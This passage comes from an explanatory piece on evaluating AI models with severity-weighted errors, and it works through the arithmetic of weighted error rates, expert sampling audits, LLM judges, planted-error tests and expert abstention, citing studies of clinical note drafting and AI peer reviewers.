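Weights also have a limited effect on a single model's score. Suppose each test case i has a weight wᵢ, and eᵢ is 1 if the model gets it wrong and 0 otherwise. Then

weighted error rate = Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ ≤ (largest weight / mean weight) · (plain error rate)

The inequality holds because replacing every weight in the numerator with the largest one cannot decrease the sum. If 50 of 1,000 questions have a weight of 100 and the rest have a weight of 1, the mean weight is 5.95, so weighting can multiply the error rate by at most 16.8. A model with a 3% error rate would reach that limit if all 30 of its errors fell on the dangerous questions, which would make its weighted error rate about 50%. If 500 questions were dangerous, weighting could at most double the rate, so disputes about weights matter most when dangerous questions are rare.

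Weighting can also lower the error rate. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) gives each example its own cost and reports cost-weighted error rates significantly lower than the unweighted ones on image, text, tabular and synthetic data. In those tests, the models must have erred more often on the lower-cost examples.

### Having experts check a sample

An overseer who suspects wrong grades can pay specialists to check some of them. In the example of unequal blindness, four of the 29 errors that the overseer called mild in B are severe. A specialist who regrades 10 of the 29 at random has an 84% chance of finding at least one. Finding one is enough to change the decision, because it raises B's apparent cost from 129 to 228. If the overseer had missed the four errors entirely, the specialist would have to search B's 1,000 cases, and checking 100 of them would give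 only a 34% chance of finding one.

Using a language-model judge for most of the work reduces the need for expert labels less than one might hope. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at most halve the number of expert labels needed. In Li's study, with 80 expert-style labels, adding the judge's verdicts narrowed the uncertainty about the difference between two versions by only 5%. When Li corrected the judge with error rates from an audit of the previous version, the average error in the comparison rose to 19.5 percentage points, from 3.8 without the correction. Specialists therefore need to check current outputs from both models.

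Experts miss things too. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. An audit can compare a model's output with the experts' own work. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports six omissions in 50 AI drafts. When six physicians wrote notes for the same cases by hand, 21 of the 36 notes left out the item that the AI had omitted. The researchers take this as a sign that the items were not critical, but it could also mean that the physicians share a blind spot. The AI drafts also contained one invention, a record of a splint that nobody had applied. This was easier to judge, and five of the six physicians removed it, while the least experienced left it in.

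### Planted errors and outcome records

Planting errors of known severity directly measures how often an overseer fails to recognize severe ones. If the overseer recognizes all the severe errors planted in A's answers but only 20% of those planted in B's, the one severe error found in B suggests that there are really 1/0.2, or five. Planted errors are often easier to spot than natural ones, which makes this estimate too low. Even with a recognition rate of 40%, the estimate for B would be 2.5 severe errors and a cost of about 278, so A would still be the right choice. An estimate based on one error is very uncertain, and the test reveals a difference in recognition rates between the models only if the planted errors resemble each model's own.

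Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* to test 12 AI systems that review scientific papers. They planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent papers, at levels they call subtle, clear and blatant. Most systems caught more errors as the errors became more blatant. On the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9% when given the same one-sentence instruction, so the choice of reviewer can matter more than any choice of severity weights.

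The severity levels used by Zubeldia and colleagues mostly describe how conspicuous an error is. Percentages that add up to more than 100 count as blatant and a wrong sign in a minor term counts as subtle, regardless of which would do more harm to someone relying on the paper. To test severity judgments, a specialist would have to plant errors that are equally conspicuous but differ in consequences. The team also acknowledges that its errors may not match the mix found in real papers. Using both human and AI reviewers may cover more of that mix. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) finds that the two flag largely different paragraphs, though a flagged paragraph need not contain an error.

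Neither audits nor planted errors can show that a severity weight of 100 is right, because both rely on someone's opinion of the consequences. Outcome records can show how often each harm follows an error, but only if they cover many cases. Suppose an overseer wants to know whether a dosing error kills 1% or 2% of patients. In 300 recorded cases, that would mean about three deaths or about six, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In 3,000 cases, it would mean about 30 or 60. For some errors, waiting for outcomes is too dangerous. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can safely release a possibly misaligned AI to find out whether the safety assessment was wrong.

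### Declining to judge

A model can also avoid a decision that depends on a doubtful cost by passing the case to an expert. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) criticizes ordinary cost-based methods for forcing an answer in every case, even when the model's probabilities are unreliable. Suppose a reliable expert can check a mushroom at 0.3 times the cost of a needless warning. At a 5% chance of poison, answering "edible" has an expected cost of 0.5 if a missed poisonous mushroom is 10 times as costly as a needless warning, and 50 if it is 1,000 times as costly. Answering "poisonous" has an expected cost of 0.95. Asking the expert has the lowest cost under both ratios, so the overseer does not need to know which is right. At a 1% chance the ratio matters again, because "edible" has an expected cost of 0.1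 or 10, and an overseer who wrongly believes the lower ratio will skip the check.

The person grading the errors can abstain as well. Suppose the overseer who recognized only one of B's severe errors had marked the other four "unsure" instead of "mild". B's cost would then be between 129 and 525. A's cost of 149 lies inside that range, so the overseer would know that they can't yet choose between A and B. This works only if overseers can tell which errors they don't understand. When they can, a specialist has to grade only four errors instead of all 80.
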